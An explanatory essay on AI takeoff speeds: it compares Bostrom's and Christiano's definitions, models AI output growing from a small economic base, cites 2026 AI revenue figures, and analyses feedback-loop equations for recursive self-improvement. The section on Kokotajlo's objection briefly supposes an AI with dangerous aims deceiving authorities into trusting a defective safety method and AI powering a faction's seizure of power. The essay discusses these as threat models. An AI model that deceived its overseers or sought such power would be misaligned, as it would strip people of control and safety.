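# Slow AI takeoff by gradual compounding from a low base: the arguments for and against

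## What a slow takeoff is, and how it is measured

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI with little influence on the world to AI with overwhelming influence. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI will gain influence much as older technologies did. In their view, each generation of tools helps build the next and the gains compound, but they start from such a low base that they take years to change the world. During those years, AI has large, visible effects, such as new industries and lost jobs, so governments and companies have a chance to respond before the most powerful systems exist. In a fast takeoff, those intermediate effects are missing or too brief to allow a response.

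Bootstrapping is using a technology repeatedly to build better versions of itself. The early rounds have little effect because the technology starts from a low base, supplying so little of total output or research that even a big improvement in it hardly changes the total. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of Google improving its search engine so that people find things 10 per cent faster. Google's own staff also search, perhaps for a couple of minutes a day, or 0.5 per cent of their working time. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their working time, so they build the next one about 1.0005 times as fast, which nobody would notice. If Google's products also drove its employees' cars, fed them and organised their thoughts, a 10 per cent improvement in all of these products might make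 the staff nearly 10 per cent more productive, and the feedback would start to matter.

The classic argument for a faster version of the loop dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of fast takeoff, quotes Good's paper at the start of his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good's premises don't specify how much better each successor is or how long it takes to build. The time it takes to build a successor is the generation time, or the time for one full turn of the feedback loop, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recommends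 that researchers measure and track it carefully. If the steps are small and the generations long, Good's machine could improve itself for decades without an explosion.

Later writers replaced the ultraintelligent machine with two milestones. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do roughly what people can do. Superintelligence substantially exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The first milestone has no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI. One requires a machine only to match a typical worker in most professions, while another requires it to equal the best experts at virtually every cognitive task.

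Recursive self-improvement, on which Good's argument depends, is AI contributing to the development of better AI, whether humans still do most of the work or none. Sarma and colleagues reserve the term for systems that automate all or nearly all of AI research. In the wider sense, it has already begun. In February 2026 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.3-Codex as "instrumental in creating itself". The wider sense fits the gradualist view that AI's contribution grows along a continuum, whereas Good saw a threshold. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a coding assistant that does 1 per cent of the work of creating a new AI, then successors that do 2, 5 or 50 per cent, and finally an AGI that can do all of it. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to make AI progress accelerate sharply. There can be plenty of self-improvement without one,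 but according to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* even a linear speed-up could bring AI research to dangerous speeds.

### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test

Bostrom defined takeoff speed as the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He thought a slow takeoff was possible but less likely than a fast or moderate one. As *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs his reasoning, human-level AI would attract money and talent, then pass a "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Improvement would probably get no harder during this time, and perhaps easier, since a new human-level machine could quickly read the whole internet or move to far more hardware. A commenter on the notes objects that developers would surely have used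 up such easy gains before reaching human level. Later evidence supports the objection at least as it applies to reading, since language models learned from much of the internet's text while they were still far below human level at most things.

Bostrom's clock is also hard to use in practice because nobody can say exactly when to start it. Sarma and colleagues cite a comparison of AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, in which the 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall, with a very uneven profile and a critical weakness in long-term memory. A system like that passes people in some domains years before it catches up in others. Two careful observers could therefore start the clock several years apart, and unless the takeoff lasts decades, that gap is as long as the interval they want to measure.

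In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that does not depend on either milestone. It uses gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. (Christiano expects the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.) "Slow" is relative here, because a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent in recent times. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which presents the two definitions together, says that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are otherwise generally ambiguous. Statisticians could check afterwards whether Christiano's test had been met.

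The two definitions can give different results for the same events. If human-level AI arrives in 2033 and superintelligence in 2036, the takeoff lasts three years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition. If businesses have also been adopting weaker AI all along, and world output doubles between 2030 and 2034 and first doubles within a single year in 2035, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. But suppose the AI arrives on the same dates and stays inside laboratories, and the world economy grows at 3 per cent a year until 2036, then doubles in a year. The takeoff is still moderate by Bostrom's definition, but it is now fast by Christiano's.

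Sarma and colleagues attribute such splits to capability gains that happen inside laboratories before deployment. Tom Davidson, who models the transition in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the time of AGI, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. The two are separated by the diffusion lag, the time from a technology's invention to its wide use. An argument about how long firms take to adopt AI therefore bears on impact takeoff, but may not apply to the pace of progress inside laboratories.

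Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, calls world output overrated as a measure, though he labels this a strong opinion, lightly held. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their debate about the 2018 test, Yudkowsky accepts the wording and predicts the opposite result. He expects growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone. He would argue that no four-year doubling will come before the first one-year doubling, if consuming the solar system over a few days counts as a one-year doubling. Even if his forecast is wrong, it illustrates a weakness of output as a measure, because growth statistics in his scenario would look ordinary up to the last day.

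*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a milder version of the worry, that AI might improve steadily yet make up so little of the economy that it barely affects total output until it is about to dominate. Christiano replied in a comment that he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50. Almost all of the increase came from worlds close to the boundary, and his probability of a truly abrupt leap had continued to fall, to below 10 per cent. He also conceded that the result might depend on how one values AI research relative to other intellectual work. A pass and a narrow fail on the test can therefore describe nearly the same history, and a forecaster's probability of "fast takeoff" is hard to interpret without knowing how far past the line they expect the world to go.

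### Duration, discontinuity and locality

Writers use "slow" and "fast" to describe three separate things: how long a takeoff lasts, whether it contains a discontinuity, and whether it happens inside one project or across the economy. A discontinuity is a jump far above the previous trend on a stated measure.

A continuous takeoff can still be over in months. Suppose the share of economic tasks that AI could do grows by a fifth every month, starting from a little over 1 per cent. It reaches 20 per cent after fifteen months and 100 per cent less than nine months later. The growth has no jumps, and the first year's data would be enough to predict the second, but a parliament that took up the matter at 20 per cent would probably still be debating it at 100. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson measures takeoff from AI that could readily automate 20 per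 cent of economic tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Assuming progress is continuous, he estimates a probability of about 15 per cent that this takes less than a year and about 60 per cent that it takes less than five. One of his reasons is that AI that could automate every task might not be much harder to develop than AI that could automate 20 per cent of them.

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that many writers say "slow" when they mean smooth, and that policymakers will hear it as "a long time from now". The post favors "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". It weakly expects smooth takeoffs to finish at an *earlier* date, because early AI would already be speeding up AI development. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting advanced AI, expects people who believe in slower takeoffs to also predict later dates for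 human-level AI. They can both be right, because the first claim assumes a fixed amount of work between today and superintelligence, which early use of AI would complete sooner. Someone who thinks AI will give researchers only limited help has reason to expect human-level AI to arrive late and superintelligence to take a long time after that.

Whether there is a discontinuity depends on what is being measured. Yudkowsky's example in Yudkowsky and Christiano is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. In his account, it added only a little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go performance. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that an AI agent can complete with 50 per cent success, measured by how long the task takes a human. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that this "time horizon" can go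 to infinity while other measures of intelligence stay finite. An agent that could complete tasks of any length at that success rate would have an infinite time horizon without being infinitely intelligent.

Locality describes whether a takeoff happens within one project or across the wider economy. In the scenario that Yudkowsky named "FOOM", a single project's AI improves itself until it outpaces the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him at length, thought it implausible that one project could quickly match the capacity of everyone else. But Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, which would be a fast takeoff that is widely shared.

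A takeoff can also be slow and concentrated in one firm. A firm's AI could design its next generation of chips and software by methods that no rival manages to copy, and over fifteen years the firm's share of world output could rise from a thousandth to a half. Its accounts would record every step, and regulators would have fifteen years to act. Hanson and Christiano differ in their central claims, although Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the gradualist torch as passing from Hanson to Christiano. Hanson's claim was mainly about locality, while Christiano's 2018 test concerns the order in which doublings of total output arrive, and would give the same result whether one firm or ten thousand produced that output.

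### Years of progress per year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology, because she finds both AGI and superintelligence too hard to define precisely enough to date. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft over the last twenty years or so. If AI became able to do *all* the intellectual work in those fields in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, they then made in each calendar year. A value of one would mean that AI had not changed the pace. At a value of ten, technology would advance during 2029 to the point that people alone would have reached in about 2039.

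In Cotra's sketch of the fast view, automating AI research starts a feedback loop that produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology changes little. Within months or even days, that AI then produces inventions that would have taken people centuries. The slow view also has an accelerating loop, but it starts only once machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. This makes the takeoff more gradual, and physical technology starts to speed up before AI can fully replace scientists. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, so Cotra's "slow" is Bostrom's "moderate". She suspects that many sceptics hold a third view, in which there is no takeoff and AI either makes research modestly faster or is needed just to maintain the old pace.

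This measure is useful because it describes what people outside AI companies would experience. But it gives poor warning, because on the fast-takeoff view it barely changes until superhuman systems already exist. Averaging across fields also loses information. If battery chemistry advances thirty years in one year and spacecraft advance one, an engineer can learn little about either field from the mean, and nothing about the bottleneck, the input or task that did not speed up with the rest.

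Cotra suggests that this one number underlies much of the current disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred. Now even people who worry little about catastrophe often expect AGI within five or ten years, or think it has already arrived, and the disagreement is over what happens next. Some expect AGI to keep economic growth at 2 per cent for a while longer, or to raise it by half a percentage point, while others expect something like first contact with an advanced alien species.

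This is her suspicion about what people believe, offered without survey data, but other work gives it some support. Sarma and colleagues describe a camp of "economic skeptics" who can accept early dates for the technology and still put the economic transformation in the 2040s or later. They also report a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question can shift such estimates by ten to fifteen years, far too little to explain a 69-year gap. Many of these experts evidently did not think that a capable machine would quickly transform the economy.

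Some of the disagreement may still come from different definitions of AGI. Cotra notes that people who give the earliest dates for AGI tend to mean a weaker form of it, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer than it is. One forecaster might date AGI to 2026 and superintelligence to 2036, while another dates them to 2033 and 2036. The first appears to expect a ten-year takeoff and the second a three-year one, though both may expect the same systems in the same years.

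## Why growth from a small base stays hidden for years

A small part of world output can grow many times over before the total changes noticeably. The simplest model adds AI's output to everyone else's, assuming that AI neither helps nor hinders human workers. Suppose that people, with the machines they already use, produce 100 units a year, and that this figure grows by 3 per cent a year. (The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1 per cent for the world in 2026, according to Our World in Data's *How fast is the global economy growing*.) AI starts at 0.1 units a year, and its output triples every year.

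| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth on the year before | AI's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.1 | – | 0.1% |
| 1 | 103.0 | 0.3 | 103.3 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 0.9 | 107.0 | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 109.3 | 2.7 | 112.0 | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 8.1 | 120.7 | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 24.3 | 140.2 | 16.2% | 17.3% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 72.9 | 192.3 | 37.1% | 37.9% |
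| 7 | 123.0 | 218.7 | 341.7 | 77.7% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 126.7 | 656.1 | 782.8 | 129.1% | 83.8% |

In this table, AI output triples every year while human output grows by 3 per cent. Total output grows by 3.2 per cent in year 1 and more than doubles in year 8 only because AI's share of it rises. Growth over the coming year equals 3 per cent plus 197 per cent of AI's present share. That second term adds a fifth of a percentage point when the share is 0.1 per cent, and 75 points when it is 38 per cent.

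Real growth also varies enough from year to year to hide AI's contribution in the early rows of the table. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) records a fall in world output of 3 per cent in 2020 and a rise of 6.5 per cent in 2021. An economist who saw growth of 4.7 per cent in year 3 of the table could explain it in several ordinary ways. If she projected that rate forward, she would expect a total of about 141 in year 8, but the total in the table is 783. If she had tracked AI's output separately, she would have seen it triple three times in a row and could have projected the rest of the table from that.

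### What a smaller base changes

If AI instead starts at 0.001 units, a hundredth of the amount in the table, its output takes about 4.2 years to reach 0.1 at a tripling a year. Human output grows by 13 per cent in that time, so AI needs slightly longer, about 4.3 years, to reach the *share* it starts with in the table. From then on, the total's growth rates repeat those in the table exactly, about 4.3 years later, because they depend only on AI's share and on the growth rates of AI and human output.

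A low base delays the transition to rapid growth but doesn't lengthen it. This is a problem for the gradualist argument, which often relies on the low base. One way to measure the warning period is from the moment world growth reaches 5 per cent a year to the start of the first year in which output doubles. If AI output triples annually, this period lasts a little over four years, whether AI started at a thousandth of the economy or a billionth. If AI output grows tenfold annually, it lasts less than two. An argument for a long, visible transition therefore needs some reason other than the low base to expect moderate AI growth.

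The extra years before the takeoff are still valuable if people use them. But they look like ordinary years, so a government that waits for unusual growth before acting won't benefit from them.

### The threefold boundary

The same model shows where Christiano's test, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, draws its line. Hold human output fixed at 1, call AI output A, and let it grow by a factor g each year. The first one-year doubling begins when

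1 + gA = 2(1 + A), so A = 1/(g − 2).

With g = 3, that happens when A = 1, the moment at which AI produces as much as people do. The total is then 2. Four years earlier A was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01, so output has almost exactly doubled over those four years. Threefold growth is therefore close to the boundary. The precise condition for a slow takeoff is

1 + A ≥ 2(1 + A/g⁴),

and solving it puts the boundary at g ≈ 2.97.

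Slower AI growth easily meets the test for a slow takeoff. If AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year (g = 2.5), total output can't double within a year until AI produces twice as much as people, and by then the total has nearly tripled in four years. At g = 4, the total can double within a year once AI produces half as much as people. The economy has then grown by only 50 per cent over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. Below g = 2, total output never doubles within a year.

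Human growth of 3 per cent a year helps the total double within four years and moves the boundary to about 3.2. So the example in the table is narrowly a slow takeoff by this definition. Its first one-year doubling starts about 6.4 years in, and the total grows by a factor of 2.2 over the four years before that.

Christiano used this additive model in his reply to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. He argued that the post's picture of AI rising from almost nothing to half the economy already contains a four-year doubling, if AI grows no faster than about threefold. He thought AI's economic output was growing faster than that, which on its own would imply a fast takeoff. This helps explain why he raised his odds of a fast takeoff to between 40 and 50 per cent, from the roughly one third that Astral Codex Ten had earlier reported. The revision probably dates from around 2023, since he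 guessed in the same comment that general AI systems were earning billions of dollars a year.

Christiano did not go higher than 50 because he expected several things to make the real takeoff slower than the sum suggests. The main one is complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than they would separately. An AI that can do an hour's work but not a month's is worth most to someone who can plan the month, and he thought there was perhaps a 30 per cent chance that this limit alone would make the takeoff unambiguously slow. AI research also needs computers and large training runs, so doubling the number of researchers, human or artificial, does not double the research. Investment is also hard to keep multiplying once it has reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

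The same reply also gives reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Very few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI labour might. If half of it did, AI progress would speed up markedly once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. An additional AI worker also adds little value today but should add more as the systems improve, which would make AI's economic contribution accelerate just before the takeoff.

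Another participant in the exchange thought complementarity, the main drag, was low enough to ignore because of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that stay slow limit the speed of a whole process. The reasoning seems to be that a person left in the loop holds a very fast machine to human pace, so the large gains come from removing people. The participant added that they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind on this point. The point matters because the additive model puts recent AI growth on the fast side of the test, and a gradualist who accepts the test needs complementarity, or some other drag, to move it back to the slow side.

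### The size of the base in 2026

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, a takeoff that was slow by his test would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI.

Revenue has now entered the lower of those ranges. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, according to the stock-market filing reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI told investors it took in $10 billion over the same period, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, the two companies' combined sales are $108 billion a year, or about 0.09 per cent of the $126.3 trillion the IMF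 projects for world output in 2026. By this measure, the world is roughly at year 0 of the table.

But sales have grown much faster than in the table. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue therefore grew by a factor of 3.1 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025, and at an annual rate of 7.5 times in 2026. Anthropic accounts for most of the recent acceleration. Its revenue grew twelvefold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Its quarterly growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 per cent in the third, but four quarters at 47 per cent would still multiply revenue by 4.7.

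These figures are a rough stand-in for the "AI output" of the model, and the errors run in both directions:

- Revenue overstates what AI adds, because much of it pays for chips, electricity and staff. Nolan gives Anthropic's operating expenses for the quarter as $17.5 billion, more than its revenue.
- It understates growth in the amount of work done when prices fall. Anthropic reckons that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters.
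- The two companies count differently. Anthropic includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out.
- The total leaves out every other AI developer, including Google, Meta and the Chinese companies.

The exact share matters little. If the share triples every year, a starting figure ten times higher or lower would make the same events happen only about two years earlier or later. An error in the growth rate affects a forecast far more.

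Suppose, purely as arithmetic, that AI output starts from this 0.09 per cent and grows at a steady rate. If it triples each year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins in early 2033, and the takeoff is slow. If it grows 4.7-fold a year, the doubling begins in the second half of 2030, when world output has risen by only about 53 per cent over the previous four years, and the takeoff is fast. The dividing line between fast and slow falls in the second half of 2032. In this model, anyone who expects the one-year doubling to begin before then has to expect a fast takeoff, because starting that early requires faster growth than a slow takeoff allows. Kokotajlo has also noted the tension between early dates and a slow takeoff, and he expects a fast one. Others expect later dates instead. Christiano thought people found a slow takeoff hard to imagine mainly because they found it hard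 to imagine transformative AI arriving in the 2030s rather than the 2020s.

This arithmetic doesn't show that the growth will continue. In the threefold case, AI output has to multiply more than a thousandfold by 2033, which requires systems that can do most of the work people do, and buyers for all of it. Epoch AI argues that growth of three or four times a year should become unsustainable as the companies approach the size of the largest firms in the world, with hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. If growth drops below threefold soon after that, the takeoff may be slow or may not happen. Spending on AI can also raise measured output before AI does much work, because a new data centre counts towards output while people are building it. Anthropic alone has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts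 $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), about twice its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Gradualists can also argue from the level of AI revenue, as opposed to its growth. They expect AI to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth explodes, whereas on the fast view the explosion could come at almost any smaller figure. Suppose a believer in fast takeoff had spread their expectations evenly over the six powers of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue has passed $100 billion without an explosion, which rules out four of the six. The remaining two held only a third of that person's original probability, so the odds should shift by a factor of three towards a slow takeoff.

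Some critics don't accept the bet because they think the AI that will take off is of a different kind from today's language models. They therefore make no prediction about what language models will earn, and they say anyone could have foreseen a market of some billions for machine translation alone. On this view, the evidence so far doesn't count against a fast takeoff. But if language models go on to earn trillions and transform whole industries before the other kind of AI arrives, the world will have had the large intermediate effects that define a slow takeoff.

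### Kokotajlo's objection to output

Kokotajlo thinks even accurately measured output is the wrong thing to watch. The point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, matters more to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe. He expects it to be a period rather than a single day. New AI capabilities would cause both the point of no return and faster economic growth, but different capabilities may cause each, and each effect has its own delay. Someone who expects the two to arrive together has to show that both the capabilities and the delays match.

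He lists several ways the point of no return could come before the world economy accelerates. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction but would be far too expensive to replace office workers. Accelerating the economy requires designing products, testing them and building factories, which could take longer than seizing power. Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems to themselves and sell none of the results. An AI with dangerous aims might only need to convince the authorities that a defective safety method had worked, and many eminent people would already be saying that it had.

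The table partly supports him. In year 3, AI produces 2.4 per cent of total output, which would be about $3 trillion a year in today's world economy. Growth that year is a respectable 4.7 per cent. A state or company that controlled much of AI's output could do a great deal with it before the growth figures looked unusual.

Kokotajlo's historical example is weaker. He argues that European powers already ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, long before world output visibly accelerated. A critic replied that Britain's population grew by about 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Even the lower rate was very high by earlier standards. Over 6,000 years, it would have multiplied the world's population about 4,000 times, whereas common estimates of the actual increase are nearer 50 times. Growth in the conquering countries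 had therefore picked up before 1700, and an observer could have seen it by looking at those countries rather than at the world total. Kokotajlo conceded that the example supported his argument less than he had thought.

Christiano makes the best reply to the general argument, which is that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could put a new system to work and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists. An AI good enough at persuasion or strategy to threaten a government would also be very valuable to ordinary businesses, so companies would probably have sold weaker versions already. This reply is strong for software sold over the internet, but it is much weaker for work that needs new factories, and it fails if a developer keeps its best systems to itself.

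Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by five conditions that hold before the point of no return: smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm about the risk, several leading projects rather than one, and a world that has already become visibly strange. He admits that these conditions are imprecise, so people could disagree afterwards about whether they had been met. He thinks the share prices of AI companies would be a better measure than world output, though still not a great one. In one of his scenarios, all five conditions hold for years before robots and self-driving cars are deployed, and world growth then jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without a period at 30 per cent in between. That takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, even though everyone had seen it coming.

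## When a feedback loop accelerates, holds steady or fades

A steady tripling of AI output each year is an assumption, and a feedback loop need not produce it. When AI helps to build better AI, the growth rate depends on how good the AI already is, so it can rise, hold steady or fall as AI improves. Most feedback loops fade. After Xerox brought out its first successful plain-paper copier in 1959, its engineers could copy documents faster, so they presumably designed the next copier a little faster too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the copier as an example of a real feedback loop that died out almost instantly.

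One equation covers all three outcomes:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of the technology, for example how much work AI can do on a given set of computers. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, controls how much the speed depends on the level already reached. When A doubles, the speed is multiplied by 2^p. If p = 1, the speed doubles too, so A grows at a constant percentage rate. That rate falls as A rises if p is below 1, and climbs if p is above 1.

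Starting from a level A₀, the solution at p = 1 is exponential growth, A = A₀e^(kt). For any other p it is

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt.

With p = 0.5, A eventually grows as the square of time, which is slower than any exponential. With p above 1, the right-hand side shrinks until it reaches zero at a definite time,

t* = A₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)k),

and A goes to infinity as that time approaches. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and on a graph the curve climbs towards a vertical line, its asymptote. People who use the equation don't expect anything to become infinite. They expect it to fit some stretch of the growth well and then fail, much as exponential growth fits bacteria in a dish until the food runs low.

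Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 0.5, each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the last. At p = 1.5, each takes 29 per cent less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

### What a low start does in each case

Set k to 1 and compare a technology that starts at 1 with one that starts at 0.01.

| p | Starts at 1: value at t = 10 | Starts at 0.01: value at t = 10 | Time the low starter takes to reach 1 |
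|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 26 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 220 | 4.6 |
| 1.5 | reached its asymptote at t = 2 | 0.04 | 18 |

At p = 0.5, the hundredfold gap shrinks to about 1.4-fold by t = 10, because the smaller technology at first grows ten times as fast in percentage terms. At p = 1, both grow at the same percentage rate and the gap stays hundredfold. At p = 1.5, the smaller one at first grows only a tenth as fast in percentage terms. It takes until t = 10 to grow from 0.01 to 0.04 and reaches its asymptote at t = 20, while the larger one reaches its asymptote at t = 2.

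The record at t = 10 would show only that single quadrupling, but the growth *rate* would already have doubled, from about 10 to about 20 per cent per unit of time.

In all three cases the speed depends only on A, so the technology that starts lower follows the same curve as the other, only later. The delay is short at p = 0.5 and very long at p = 1.5. But even at p = 1.5, once the technology that starts lower reaches 1, at t = 18, it takes the same two units of time to reach its asymptote as the one that began there. A low base therefore delays the takeoff of an accelerating loop without slowing it, as it does with the steady tripling.

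### Where p comes from in AI research

To find p for AI research, several recent models borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work and having to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52 per cent. The exponent β, which is above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms. On Jones's account, technology has still grown exponentially because the population has too.

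When the research workforce grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, A doubles r times.

AI changes what L depends on. A company's supply of AI researchers is roughly its computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of its software, A, so L = CA. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* puts this into Jones's equation and gets

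dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β).

With compute fixed, p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, uses Davidson's term "software-only singularity" for this kind of accelerating growth on a fixed stock of compute.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. With a fixed human staff, p = 0.5 and progress fades. Once AI does all the research, p = 1.1 and progress accelerates. Each doubling of efficiency takes 41 per cent more useful research than the last, but the doubled AI workforce does 52 per cent more of it per month, so the doubling takes 7 per cent less time. If β is 0.75 instead, each doubling takes 68 per cent more research while the workforce still does only 52 per cent more per month. Each doubling then takes 11 per cent longer than the one before, and progress fades even though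 AI does all the research. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration. Published central estimates of r for software range from 0.8 to 4, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. These estimates don't settle whether progress in fully automated AI research would accelerate or fade.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same kind of condition by adding the strengths of two feedback loops. In the first, the current level of the algorithms directly affects how easy they are to improve. This loop has strength 1 − β in Jones's equation. The second works through AI's contribution to research and has strength λ in the simple case. Progress accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1.

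Compute need not stay fixed, either. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, and spillovers between fields of technology. In its model, growth accelerates if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, so a software research loop that would fade by itself could still be part of an accelerating economy. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Because the economic loop runs through sales and investment, it should show up in economic statistics before then, whereas a loop inside one company's data centres would not.

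### Generations and the time between them

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, with every small gain feeding back at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, works out what happens when gains arrive in steps.

If each generation adds the square of the current level, starting from 1, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of this rule has p = 2 and would reach infinity in the time it takes to build the first successor. The stepped version never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date and each adds a finite amount. As long as the generation time is fixed or stays above some minimum, no rate of improvement per generation can produce a singularity.

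A singularity requires generations to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would take over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the whole series is over within four years. Generations can also keep getting shorter without fitting into a finite period. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit. If the total length is finite, each generation needs to add only a constant amount of improvement, or even a slowly diminishing amount as long as the total improvement still grows without limit.

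Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero. Within seconds, an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that prompts a model and gives it tools. Improving a model's main training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. The very short loops improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out if the rest stays the same.

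From this he derives a likely sequence of phases. At first people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at human speed. Then AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generations, so the growth rate rises. Eventually the generations can't get any shorter. If each one still improves AI by a constant proportion, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster, at machine speed. Finally AI approaches a ceiling and levels off. This ceiling may be well below the best intelligence that physics allows, because the training data or the type of hardware may impose a lower limit.

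A takeoff that follows this sequence could still be fast. If the shortest possible generation were one month and each one improved AI by 50 per cent, the machine-speed exponential would multiply A about 130-fold a year. Ord's mathematics removes the vertical asymptote, but a takeoff could still be too fast to respond to. It also refutes the common inference that ever-accelerating growth must lead to a singularity. If monthly growth rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, and kept rising in the same way, A would still be finite on every future date.

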